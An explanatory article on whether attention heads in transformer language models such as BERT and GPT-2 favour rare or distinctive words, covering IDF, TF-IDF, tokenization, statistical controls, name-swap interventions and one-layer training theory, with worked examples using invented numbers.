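# Whether attention in neural language models tracks rare or distinctive words

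## Attention weights and measures of word rarity

Attention determines how much each word in a text contributes to a neural language model's processing of another. It does this through attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that anyone with access to the model's internals can inspect. A natural guess is that large weights fall on rare or distinctive words, such as names, technical terms and the few words that reveal a text's topic. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found that attending to rare words was one of three roles they could identify in parts of a translation model. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, compared attention weights in the language model BERT with inverse document frequency, a rarity score that search engines have used for decades.

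The reasoning that leads people to expect attention to track rare words comes from document search. In 1995 Church and Gale observed, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, that low-frequency words tend to be rich in content. The words "the", "of" and "was" reveal nothing about a news story, while "boycott" alone more or less gives the subject. A model might therefore do well to draw most heavily on words like "boycott". But language models learn by predicting words, which takes grammar as well as topic, and some of the most common English words matter a great deal for that. For example, "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Whether attention follows rarity therefore has to be measured, which requires a clear account of both attention and rarity.

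### How a transformer computes attention weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. The standard 2017 model had six layers on its input side, eight heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers.

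Within a head, each position's vector yields three shorter vectors (of 64 numbers each in the 2017 model) through multiplication by three matrices that the model learned in training. The query belongs to the position that receives information. The key belongs to a position that might supply it, and the match between query and key determines how much it supplies. The value is the content that passes across. For a receiving position *i* and a supplying position *j*, the attention weight is

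$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The dot product q·k is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and d_k is the number of entries in each vector. Dividing by √d_k keeps vectors with many entries from producing very large scores. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k, so its typical size is 8 when d_k is 64. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output at position *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

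This example shows the steps, using invented vectors and the text "sweet sweet nurse love", a toy document from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, with its punctuation removed. The query at "love" is (2, 0, 1, 0), so d_k is 4 and the divisor is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
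| sweet | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 |
| sweet | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 |
| nurse | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.610 |
| love | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.225 |

If the value is (1, 0) for each "sweet", (0, 1) for "nurse" and (1, 1) for "love", the output at "love" is about (0.39, 0.83), mostly the content of "nurse". (In a real model the two copies of "sweet" would have somewhat different keys, because the model also encodes position.)

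This calculation does not use word frequency, so any preference a head has for rare words must come from the token vectors and matrices learned in training. The weights are also shares of a fixed total, so deleting "nurse" from the text raises the weight on "love" from 0.22 to 0.58, even though "love" itself is unchanged. A weight does not reflect the length of the value vector, and a short value vector adds little to the output even when its weight is high. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "nurse" already contains information from the other words, so a large weight on that position is only loosely a weight on the word itself.

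In models that read from left to right, the total attention a word receives depends partly on its position. BERT reads in both directions, so each position gives weight to every position before and after it. The GPT models read from left to right and set the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights exactly 0. If a left-to-right head spreads its weight evenly over the available positions in a four-token text, the first token receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and the last receives 0.25. In BERT, a head that spreads its weight evenly would give every token a total of 1. A rare word near the start of a text can thus receive a lot of attention in a GPT model simply because of its position. Attention sinks, which are tokens such as the very first one that receive very large weights although they carry little information,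 can skew the totals further.

The version of BERT that Choi and colleagues studied has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 20 tokens produces 144 tables of 400 weights each, or 57,600 weights in all. Anyone who claims that "attention" favours rare words therefore has to specify which heads and layers they mean, or how they averaged them.

Older text classifiers had far fewer attention weights than transformers. Vaswani and colleagues report that before 2017, attention was nearly always used with a recurrent network, which processes words one after another and carries a running summary forward. A typical classifier, such as one that labels film reviews as positive or negative, ran a recurrent network over the text and put a single attention layer on top. That layer gave each word one weight, so a twenty-word text had twenty weights. The layer often computed them with a small neural network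 instead of a dot product, and the weighted sum went straight to the final decision. These weights are much easier to read as a ranking of the words by importance than the weights in a transformer, where each head feeds further layers. A finding about one kind of model need not hold for the other.

### Corpus frequency, IDF and TF-IDF

Corpus frequency, the simplest measure of rarity, is how often a token occurs in a large body of text, usually the training data. Researchers often take its logarithm because word counts range from one to many millions. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is based on how many documents contain the word, regardless of how often it appears in each.

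IDF goes back to Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*. Librarians had treated the specificity of an index term as a matter of meaning, with "tea" more specific than "beverage". Spärck Jones proposed to treat it as a matter of use. A term that turns up in most of a collection does little to tell its documents apart, however precise its meaning: in one test collection of 200 documents, the stem "flow-" occurred in 144. The original weight was a whole number that dropped by one each time the number of documents containing the term doubled, so that in this collection a term found in 90 documents had weight 2 and a term found in three had weight 7. The modern form, which Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, gives as the most commonly cited, is

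$$\text{IDF}(t) = \log \frac{N}{n_t}$$

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n_t the number that contain the term t. The base of the logarithm only changes the scale. (Spärck Jones called the document count "collection frequency", a name that later writers use for the total number of occurrences, so older papers need careful reading.)

The 1972 experiments also give reason for caution about the rare-word hypothesis, because common words were needed even in search, where IDF worked well. Weighting rare terms more heavily improved search in all three test collections, but deleting the very frequent terms made it worse. The largest share of relevant documents that a search could find fell by at least 30 per cent, and in one collection it fell from 75 to 25 per cent.

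TF-IDF multiplies a word's IDF by its term frequency, the number of times it occurs in a given document. *A statistical significance testing approach for measuring term burstiness* (Sarria Hurtado, Mullen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Salton and Yang's 1973 work. Unlike corpus frequency and IDF, which give a word one score for a whole collection, TF-IDF scores it separately in each document, so it is the usual measure of how distinctive a word is of a particular text.

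All three are easy to compute for the first document in Jurafsky and Martin's toy collection. The collection has four documents: "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?", "Sweet sorrow", "How sweet is love?" and "Nurse!". Together they contain 11 words, not counting punctuation. The scores below use base-10 logarithms.

| Word | Corpus frequency | Documents containing it | IDF | Count in this document | TF-IDF |
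| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sweet | 4 of 11 | 3 of 4 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.250 |
| nurse | 2 of 11 | 2 of 4 | 0.301 | 1 | 0.301 |
| love | 2 of 11 | 2 of 4 | 0.301 | 1 | 0.301 |

"Sweet" comes last by every measure, but only narrowly on TF-IDF, where a third use would raise its score to 0.375 and put it first. Jurafsky and Martin use a damped term frequency, 1 + log₁₀(count), reasoning that a hundred uses do not make a word a hundred times as relevant. With damping, "sweet" scores 0.163 in the actual document and would still come last with a third use, at 0.185. Two studies that report a correlation with TF-IDF may therefore rank the same words differently.

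To compare these scores with the invented attention weights, a researcher must choose whether to average or add the weights of a repeated word, because each occurrence has its own weight but all occurrences share one rarity score. Averaging gives "sweet" a weight of 0.083, while adding its two weights gives 0.165, not far below the 0.225 on "love". The choice affects how closely attention appears to follow TF-IDF, which itself rises with repetition.

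Corpus frequency and IDF usually agree closely on how rare a word is. Church and Gale took 193 words from a 50-million-word collection of 1989 Associated Press stories and found a correlation of −0.994 between the logarithm of a word's frequency and its IDF. A finding that attention rises with IDF can therefore hardly be separated from an effect of plain frequency, unless the study uses words on which the two measures disagree. For example, "boycott" and "somewhat" each occurred about 1,000 times in the collection, but "boycott" appeared in 676 stories and "somewhat" in 979. If the uses of each word had been spread at random across the 85,432 stories, both words would have appeared in slightly more than 1,000. "Somewhat" comes close to that number, whereas "boycott" is concentrated in stories about boycotts. Linguists call this concentration burstiness, and Church and Gale measured it elsewhere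 as the number of uses per document containing the word, which is about 1.5 for "boycott" and 1.03 for "somewhat".

Church and Gale also found that the gap between a word's actual IDF and the IDF expected by chance was largest for words of middling frequency, such as "Germans", and smaller for very rare and very common words. These figures undercut the assumption that the rarest words are the most telling, and Church and Gale conjectured that the best keywords are in the middle range.

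### Five properties that come apart

People tend to conflate five properties of a word when they make informal claims about attention and "important" words: being rare in the corpus, being distinctive of the document, being a name, being unexpected in context, and occurring only once in the text. This invented news item shows that the properties can occur separately: "John backed the boycott. The boycott had spread to Burkina Faso, he said, stirring his tea with a pen." The entries below are ordinary judgements about English news writing, not measurements.

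| Word | Rare in the corpus | Distinctive of this text | Name | Unexpected in context | Occurs once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | no | no | yes | partly | yes |
| boycott | fairly | yes | no | at first use | no |
| Faso | yes | yes | part of one | no | yes |
| pen | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| with | no | no | no | no | yes |

Names and rare words overlap only loosely. "John", for example, is one of the more common words in English print. Jurafsky and Martin give IDF figures for Shakespeare's 37 plays. "Romeo" occurs in only one play, so it has the highest possible IDF, 1.57. But "salad", which occurs in two plays, has a higher IDF (1.27) than "Falstaff", which occurs in four (0.967). An attention head that favoured names would therefore give more weight to "Falstaff" than to "salad", while a head that favoured high IDF would do the opposite.

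A rare word can be easy to predict. "Faso" hardly ever occurs in English except after "Burkina", and almost no other word can follow "Burkina". The usual measure of unexpectedness is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. If "Faso" makes up one word in a million, it scores about 20 bits without context, but if the preceding word makes it 98 per cent likely, it scores 0.03 bits in context. A common word can also be unexpected, as when "pen" appears where a reader would expect "spoon". IDF is also the negative logarithm of a probability, so many writers have treated it as a measure of information. Robertson advises against this. IDF uses the probability that a document contains the word at all, while a language model uses the probability that the word fills a particular slot, and moving from one to the other takes assumptions that are hard to defend.

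Occurring only once is the weakest of the five measures. Nearly every word in a single sentence occurs once, even common ones like "with". In longer texts, occurring once even counts against a word being distinctive, because topical words tend to repeat. A story that mentions a boycott will probably mention it again, and the repetition raises the word's TF-IDF score. Sentence length also matters when the rare word is defined as the least frequent token in the sentence, as Voita and colleagues defined it, because every sentence has such a token, even if it is a common word like "good".

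The properties also differ in where a model could get them. Repetition can be found in the text itself, while corpus frequency and IDF depend on a whole collection. Choi and colleagues point out that BERT's training never computes these two measures and that BERT has no access to the collection when it processes a text. A model whose attention follows IDF must therefore have stored something like it in its parameters.

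### When a rare word is several tokens

Every measure so far treats a word as one unit, but most language models split rare words into several. A model has a fixed vocabulary, about 32,000 or 37,000 tokens in the translation models of Vaswani and colleagues and 30,522 in BERT, and it builds words outside that vocabulary from smaller parts. *Tokenization*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes the most common procedure, byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words become single tokens, but the vocabulary fills up before the parts of rare words are all merged. The textbook chapter *Tokenizers* gives the example of "unforeseen", which becomes "un", "fore" and "seen".

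The vocabulary is thus a product of corpus frequency, and it hides some of the rarity that a researcher wants to study. For example, "unforeseen" is an uncommon word, but its token "seen" is very common. A study that looks up frequency token by token will count part of the rare word as common. Choi and colleagues computed IDF for each of BERT's tokens, which suits the model's units but can differ considerably from the IDF of whole words. Context scores change as well. "Seen" is not very surprising after "un" and "fore", so the word's unexpectedness comes mostly from its opening tokens.

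When a word is split into several tokens, their attention weights have to be combined, and the method of combining them can create an apparent preference for rare words. In a text of ten tokens, a head that attends uniformly gives each token 0.1. If "unforeseen" is split into "un", "fore" and "seen", adding the weights gives it 0.3, against 0.1 for each unsplit word. Since rare words are split more often, attention will seem to favour them. Averaging the weights removes that bias but can hide attention concentrated on one part of a word. If a head puts 0.3 on "seen" and nothing on "un" and "fore", the word averages 0.1, the same as under uniform attention. Keeping only single-token words avoids both problems but excludes many of the rarest words, including many unusual names.

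## How to test whether attention follows rarity

A claim that attention follows rarity can be about average attention, particular heads or contributions, and each version needs its own test. The first is that rare words receive larger weights than common ones, averaged over every head and layer. The second is much weaker, because it is true if even one head consistently gives rare words more weight. Voita and colleagues made a claim of this kind. The third is about how much a token adds to a head's output, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured by multiplying the attention weight by the length of the vector it scales.

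Different ways of measuring attention can give different results. Suppose one head gives a name a weight of 0.3 and "the" a weight of 0.1, while another does the reverse. Both words average 0.2, so the average shows no effect of rarity even though one head gives the rarer word more weight. Or suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.6 and a name 0.3, but the vector for "the" has length 0.2 and the vector for the name has length 2. Multiplying weight by length gives a contribution of 0.12 for "the" and 0.60 for the name, so the name contributes five times as much even though "the" has twice the weight.

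A correlation of zero between rarity and average attention is therefore evidence only against the claim that attention follows rarity on average. The claim that particular heads follow rarity requires a separate test for each head, and with 144 heads in BERT, some will appear to favor rare words by chance.

### What a perfect match would look like

Take a head that scores words by content alone, so that a word's score depends neither on its position nor on the attending word. Let s(w) be the score of word w after the division by √d_k, and n(w) the number of times w occurs in the text. Each occurrence enters the softmax as exp(s(w)), so all the occurrences together receive the share

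$$A(w) = \frac{n(w)\,\exp(s(w))}{\sum_u n(u)\,\exp(s(u))}$$

where the sum runs over the distinct words u in the text. Normalised TF-IDF, which is each word's TF-IDF divided by the total for the text, has the same form with IDF(w) in place of exp(s(w)). Attention therefore equals normalised TF-IDF in every text exactly when s(w) = log IDF(w), give or take a constant that is the same for all words and cancels out. (In a left-to-right model, n(w) counts only the occurrences up to the attending position.)

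IDF is already a logarithm, so the required score is the logarithm of a logarithm and rises slowly as words get rarer. A word found in one document in 1,000 has three times the IDF of a word found in one in ten, so its score should be higher by log 3, or about 1.1. If a head's score equalled IDF itself, calculated with natural logarithms, the rarer word would get 100 times the weight of the more common one.

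The difference matters even in Jurafsky and Martin's four-word document, "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?":

| Word | Count | Share if attention is uniform | Share if s = IDF | Share if s = log IDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sweet | 2 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.293 |
| nurse | 1 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.353 |
| love | 1 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.353 |

Both non-uniform heads give a single "nurse" more weight than a single "sweet", and both would show a perfect rank correlation with IDF when measured per occurrence. But only the head with s = log IDF reproduces TF-IDF; the other still ranks "sweet" first in total weight. A high rank correlation with IDF is therefore much weaker evidence than a match with TF-IDF.

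No real head's attention weights can match TF-IDF exactly on all texts. A word that occurs in every document has an IDF of 0, which would require a score of minus infinity, but softmax gives every available token some positive weight. Contributions are less constrained because they also depend on the length of the vector, which multiplies the weight. A head that gave every word the same score would still produce contributions proportional to TF-IDF if the vector lengths were proportional to IDF.

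### Choosing the texts, the counts and the weights

The test texts should be varied, because a head's behaviour on one narrow kind of text can be misleading. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On varied text, the head also linked the two tokens of years such as 1776 and the parts of long words. For example, it attended from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". Someone who had tested the head only on technical prose might have concluded that it attends to rare words.

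Rarity scores ideally come from the model's own training data. Kobayashi and colleagues reproduced BERT's training data for this purpose, but the makers of many recent models do not release theirs. Counts from other text seem to be a good substitute. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) built test sentences from common, rare and very rare words, using general estimates of English word frequency. In each of seven open-weight models, probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer, with rank correlations between 0.979 and 0.993.

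The researcher also has to choose which attending positions, layers and heads to measure. Choi and colleagues measured attention only from the marker that BERT places at the start of a text, whose vector often serves as a summary of the whole text. For each head in the last layer, they correlated the weights at that position with IDF within each search query, then averaged the correlations over all the queries. This method can identify individual heads that give rare words more weight, but only in that layer and at that position. Kobayashi and colleagues instead averaged each token's weight over all attending positions and all 144 heads, then computed a single rank correlation over the tokens of all their texts. Their method suits the claim about average attention, but it would miss a few heads that give rare words more weight if the other heads gave more weight to common words.

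### Summing or averaging a word's weights

Summing and averaging a repeated word's weights can give opposite answers. Take the ten-token text "the crew left the ship before the storm hit Antwerp", with these invented weights:

| Word | Occurrences | Average weight | Summed weight | Multiple of the uniform share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Antwerp | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
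| each of the other six | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

"Antwerp" ranks first and "the" last by average weight, but "the" ranks first by summed weight because it occurs three times. Comparing the weights with uniform attention resolves the conflict. Uniform attention would give each token 0.1, so "the" would total 0.3 and "Antwerp" 0.1. "The" receives 0.8 times its uniform share and "Antwerp" 1.6 times, whether the researcher sums or averages.

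In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) scored BERT's heads by dividing the average weight on a chosen set of tokens by the average weight on all tokens in the text. They applied the score to neighbouring words, grammatical relations and special markers, but it could also be applied to the rarest tokens in each text. In a left-to-right model, the share each token would get under uniform attention shrinks as the text goes on, so the division has to happen at each attending position before any averaging.

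The uniform-attention baseline is also needed because word counts alone can make summed attention correlate with TF-IDF. Under uniform attention, a word's summed weight is proportional to its count, which is one of the two factors in TF-IDF. If all the words in a text had similar IDF, uniform attention would match TF-IDF almost perfectly, even though it doesn't depend on content. A correlation between summed attention and TF-IDF is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the correlation under uniform attention on the same text.

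### Correlating within each text

The correlation should be calculated separately for each text, because pooling tokens from different texts mixes in differences between the texts, such as length. A head that attends uniformly gives each token a weight of 0.1 in a ten-token headline and 0.01 in a hundred-token article. If the headlines contain rarer words on average, the pooled data will show attention rising with rarity, although the head ignores the words. Pooling can also lower a correlation, as *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* points out for experimental data in general. Correlating one average per text is no safer. *Repeated Measures Correlation* gives a hypothetical example with ten people and five measurements each, where the correlation within people is 0.96 but the correlation between the ten averages is 0.13.

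Averaging can also make a weak relationship look perfect. Suppose a text has nine words in three bands of rarity, and the attention figures are multiples of the uniform share:

| IDF | Attention to the three words | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3, 1.0, 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4, 1.1, 1.8 | 1.1 |

Across the nine words, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between IDF and attention is 0.14 and the rank correlation is 0.32. IDF accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation in attention. Across the three band averages, both correlations are exactly 1. The averages correctly show that attention rises a little with IDF, but they leave out the differences within each band, which span a range seven times as wide as the differences between the averages.

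*Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization*, a study of brain recordings, rejects grouping trials and averaging them before correlating because this "would arbitrarily inflate the estimated correlation value". Measurement noise is a reason to do some averaging with brain recordings, but attention weights contain no such noise because the model computes them exactly. Their scatter comes from things like position, context and the attending word, so a claim about attention to individual words has to account for it.

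### Controlling for what goes with rarity

Rare words differ from common ones in several ways that could attract attention by themselves, including their position. *TNT-KID* (2020) describes a transformer trained to pick out keywords, in which attention peaked at the beginning of the document in seven of eight heads. If a news story introduces its names in the opening lines, such heads will appear to favour names even if they respond only to position. Comparing words at similar positions or, in a left-to-right model, at similar distances from the attending word corrects for this.

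Part of speech is another possible confound, because rare words such as names and technical terms are mostly nouns, while the most common words are mostly articles, prepositions and pronouns. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) compared GPT-2's attention with part-of-speech tags. The simplest control is to repeat the correlation between attention and rarity among nouns alone. If it disappears, the head may attend more to nouns regardless of their rarity.

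To control for repetition, researchers need to analyze first occurrences separately, since some heads attend to earlier copies of the current word and topical words tend to recur. To control for token splitting, they need to use single-token words or group words by number of tokens. A regression can include all these variables at once, but it works poorly when they are strongly correlated with rarity. If almost every rare word in the sample is a name, the regression has few cases for separating the effect of rarity from the effect of being a name, so matched sentences work better.

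Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, shows that matched sentences are useful but can easily leave a confound in place. Balogh used 100 sets of three sentences to look for attention heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a word has already occurred. One sentence in each set repeated a word such as "doctor", one had no repetition and one used a synonym such as "physician". Four heads gave repeated words between 51 and 146 times as much attention as the baseline.

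Balogh then tested whether these heads made more mistakes as the number of distinct words grew, but the texts also got longer. One head's error rate followed the predicted curve with an R² of 0.99. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, the curve disappeared. The head attended to the earlier text whatever words it contained, and the fit had come from text length.

### Searching through many heads

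If no head in BERT followed rarity, testing all 144 at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce about seven false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Balogh used this correction for GPT-2 small, which also has 144 heads.

Searching many heads for the highest correlation also exaggerates the size of the effect. If the weights of 144 heads varied independently and at random, the highest correlation on a single 20-token text would exceed 0.5 more than four times in five. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the best head on one half of the texts and reporting its correlation on the other half. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* described a similar problem in brain imaging, where studies often reported correlations above 0.8 between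 brain activity and personality, higher than the reliability of the measurements should allow.

Using more texts reduces the role of luck, but an average over them can still mislead. Pande and colleagues show a BERT head whose average score would pass a threshold of three times the uniform share. Its scores varied widely, with very high scores on a few texts, so a statistical test could not establish that the true mean was above the threshold. They therefore test each head's scores across many texts before assigning it a role.

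Statistical significance only rules out chance, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also comparing the trained model with a copy that has random weights. In its main example, the paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and finds "significant" correlations between the network's activity and the reviews' sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests removes that result, but some other effects are larger than chance and still no larger than in a random network.

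This comparison is especially useful for rarity because a random network keeps some of the confounds. Copies of the same word still start from the same vector, and a left-to-right model still favours early positions. Any preference for rare words that appears only in the trained model must have come from training. Balogh also ran this check and found no repetition-detecting heads in a GPT-2 with random weights.

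### Separating position from content in GPT-2

In the first layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, a researcher can calculate the effect of position directly, because the layer's input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) expands the attention score into six terms. For a given attending token, three of them depend on which token it attends to: one measures that token's match with the attending token, one measures its match with the attending token's position, and one depends on that token alone. The other three depend in the same ways on the position of the token it attends to.

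Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the attention weight on position j becomes

$$a_j = \frac{P_j \, C(w_j)}{\sum_m P_m \, C(w_m)}$$

where P is the position factor and C the content factor. The separation is not quite exact, because the model first divides each summed vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on the token and the position together.

Suppose the position factor is 0.5 for the preceding token and 0.1 for a token ten places back, while the content factor is 1 for "the" and 3 for a rare name. The product is then 0.3 for the name ten places back and 0.5 for an adjacent "the", even though the head would give the name three times the weight of "the" at the same position. Raw weights would not show this preference, but dividing them by the position factor recovers it. In the earlier formula for a perfect match, the count n(w) becomes the sum of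 the position factors at the places where w occurs, so nearby copies count for more.

A token's own term is the closest thing in GPT-2 to the content score s(w) in that formula. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it from the model's weights alone and compared it with token counts from a large collection of web pages. Its rank correlation with frequency was −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, so the weights of both heads tend to give rare tokens higher scores.

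This tendency does not make head 7 a rare-word head in practice. The head also helps reassemble split words and names. At the token "iens", its strongest match among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary is "sap", as in "sapiens", and it gives most of its weight to the nearest tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues removed each term in turn and recalculated the weights, a token's own term had a large effect, but so did the match between tokens and two of the position terms.

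The method does not work for many newer models. A token's own term exists only because GPT-2 adds a constant, called a bias, when it computes queries, and Llama 3 and Gemma 2 do not. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys also lack a separate position vector. Even in GPT-2, the method applies only to the first layer, after which token and position information mix.

### Swapping a rare name for a common one

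Even with good controls, a correlation cannot show that rarity itself attracts attention, because a rare name also differs from a common one in its origin, its associations and the texts it appears in. In an intervention, a researcher changes only the name and records how much attention weight a head gives to that position each time. The test needs many rare and many common names, because any single pair differs in more than frequency.

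Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) made such a swap in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, but they measured answers rather than attention weights. They put the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent first names in US records into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. After fine-tuning, name frequency had no detectable effect on accuracy in GPT-2, BERT or RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), but it still affected how consistently each model answered across names. The same design would work for attention if the weight on the name were measured instead.

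*Reducing Sensitivity on Speaker Names for Text Generation from Dialogues* (2023) notes that the most frequent name strings often have other meanings, as "Mark" and "Will" do, so a plain count overstates how common they are as names. Its examples of rare names include "Makinzy" and "Diyanna", which a tokenizer is likely to split. Two swapped names should have the same number of tokens, because replacing a split name with "John" would change the token count and shift the position of everything after it.

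White and Arase provide a template for ordinary words. They filled the same grammatical patterns with words from three frequency bands, with 67,000 sentence pairs per band. On their logarithmic frequency scale, one point is a tenfold difference, and a score of 3 means about one occurrence per million words. The common band runs from 3.5 to 5.5 and the rarest from 1.2 to 2.2.

A rare replacement may also be less expected in its context, which can reduce attention. *Attention-likelihood relationship in transformers* (2023) reports that when unexpected words were put into a text, the models drew less on those words' own positions to represent them, particularly in higher layers. A test that swaps names should therefore record the probability the model assigns to each name in its slot, because a drop in attention due to surprise could cancel out a rise due to rarity.

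An intervention can also show that a head that seems to favor names responds to something else. Luger and colleagues studied another head in Claude Haiku 3.5, whose top tokens by average attention were mostly places, with some people and teams. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an ordinary "a" with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of 0.27. The head seemed to respond to a country that did not fit the rest of the text, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". A test based only on token frequency would have counted this as strong attention to one of the most common words in English.

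Researchers use activation patching to test whether a head's response to a name affects the model's output. They run the model on both versions of a text, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the results are sensitive to details of the method. The choice of replacement also limits what the test can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden, which reveals components that distinguish the two but not ones that respond to political leaders in general. Similarly, swapping a rare name for a common one cannot reveal a head that attends to all names equally. To find such a head, a researcher would have to replace the name with an ordinary noun.

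## What theories of training predict

Any preference for rare words has to come from training. Two groups of researchers have worked out mathematically which words gain attention as a one-layer transformer trains. Their results appear to disagree, but neither group found that training favours words for being rare. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, proved that words tied to one continuation gain attention, while words that occur with many continuations lose it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, proved that attention first concentrates on the most frequent word.

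### Words tied to one continuation gain attention

The model of Tian and colleagues predicts the next token from the last token of a text, called the query token, and the tokens before it, called contextual tokens. A single attention head computes a weighted average of the contextual tokens, and an output layer turns that average into a prediction. The researchers treat the attention score between query token *m* and contextual token *l* as one number, z_ml, which training adjusts directly, instead of following queries, keys and token vectors separately. All scores start at 0, so attention is uniform at first.

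The texts fall into classes, one for each possible next token *n*. Each class has its own probabilities P(l|n) for the contextual tokens. The next token also fixes the query token, although several next tokens can share the same one. In a very long text, the proportion of each token approaches its probability, so all the copies of *l* together receive the attention

$$c_{l|n} = \frac{P(l|n)\,\exp(z_{ml})}{\sum_{l'} P(l'|n)\,\exp(z_{ml'})}$$

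This is the earlier formula for a head that scores words by content, with probabilities in place of counts.

A token is *distinct* if it can occur with exactly one next token, and *common* if it can occur with two or more. (In this section "common" has only this meaning, and "frequent" refers to corpus frequency.) With ż for the rate at which training changes a score, the main theorem has two parts:

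- Every distinct token gains: ż_ml > 0.
- If there is only one common token, and at least one next token that follows *m* has a distinct token, the common token loses: ż_ml < 0.

The mathematics becomes much harder when there are several common tokens. Tian and colleagues' proof that all of them lose attention covers only a symmetric case, in which all next tokens share one query token, the distinct tokens of each class have matching probabilities, and each common token is equally probable in every class.

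The result makes sense because the output layer has to distinguish the averages for different next tokens. Weight on a common token makes those averages more alike, while weight on a distinct token makes them less alike.

Distinct tokens do not all gain at the same speed. For a distinct token,

$$\dot z_{ml} = \eta_Z\, \xi_n\, f_{nl}^2$$

where η_Z is the learning rate of the attention layer, ξ_n is a positive number shared by all the distinct tokens of *n*, and f_nl is the attention to *l*, rescaled so that the squares for all tokens add up to 1. A token with ten times as much attention therefore gains score 100 times as fast. Since attention starts out uniform, the early leader is simply the distinct token that occurs most often in texts leading to *n*.

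This process slows as the output layer improves, because the errors that drive the learning shrink. Otherwise, one token would end up with all the attention. After about 2K ln(M)/η_Y training steps, where K is the number of next tokens, M the vocabulary size and η_Y the output layer's learning rate, the leading token's advantage grows only logarithmically. Attention then appears to stop changing, usually with several tokens still sharing it.

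### Distinct does not mean rare

"Distinct" refers to how much a word helps predict the next token, and a frequent word can help a great deal. Suppose every text ends in "the", followed by "court" in half the texts (the legal ones) and "match" in the other half (the sports ones). The table gives invented proportions for the legal texts. The sports texts have the same proportions, with "striker" in place of "judge" and "offside" in place of "tort", so the symmetric version of the theorem applies. The last two columns, calculated from the equations of Tian and colleagues, show attention in the legal texts at the start of training and after the score of "judge" has risen by 0.5.

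| Word | Share of legal texts | Share of sports texts | Type | IDF in 20-word texts | Attention at the start | Attention later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| judge | 60% | 0 | distinct | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.852 |
| said | 36% | 36% | common | 0.00 | 0.360 | 0.114 |
| tort | 2% | 0 | distinct | 0.78 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Antwerp | 2% | 2% | common | 0.48 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

"Judge", one of the most frequent words in the collection, gains nearly all the attention that "said" loses. "Tort" is rare, has the highest IDF and predicts "court" just as reliably, yet its share of attention falls. Its score rises, as the theorem requires, but so slowly that the total gain could never exceed 0.0006, however large the lead of "judge" became. "Antwerp" is also rare, but it doesn't help predict the next word, and its score falls slightly.

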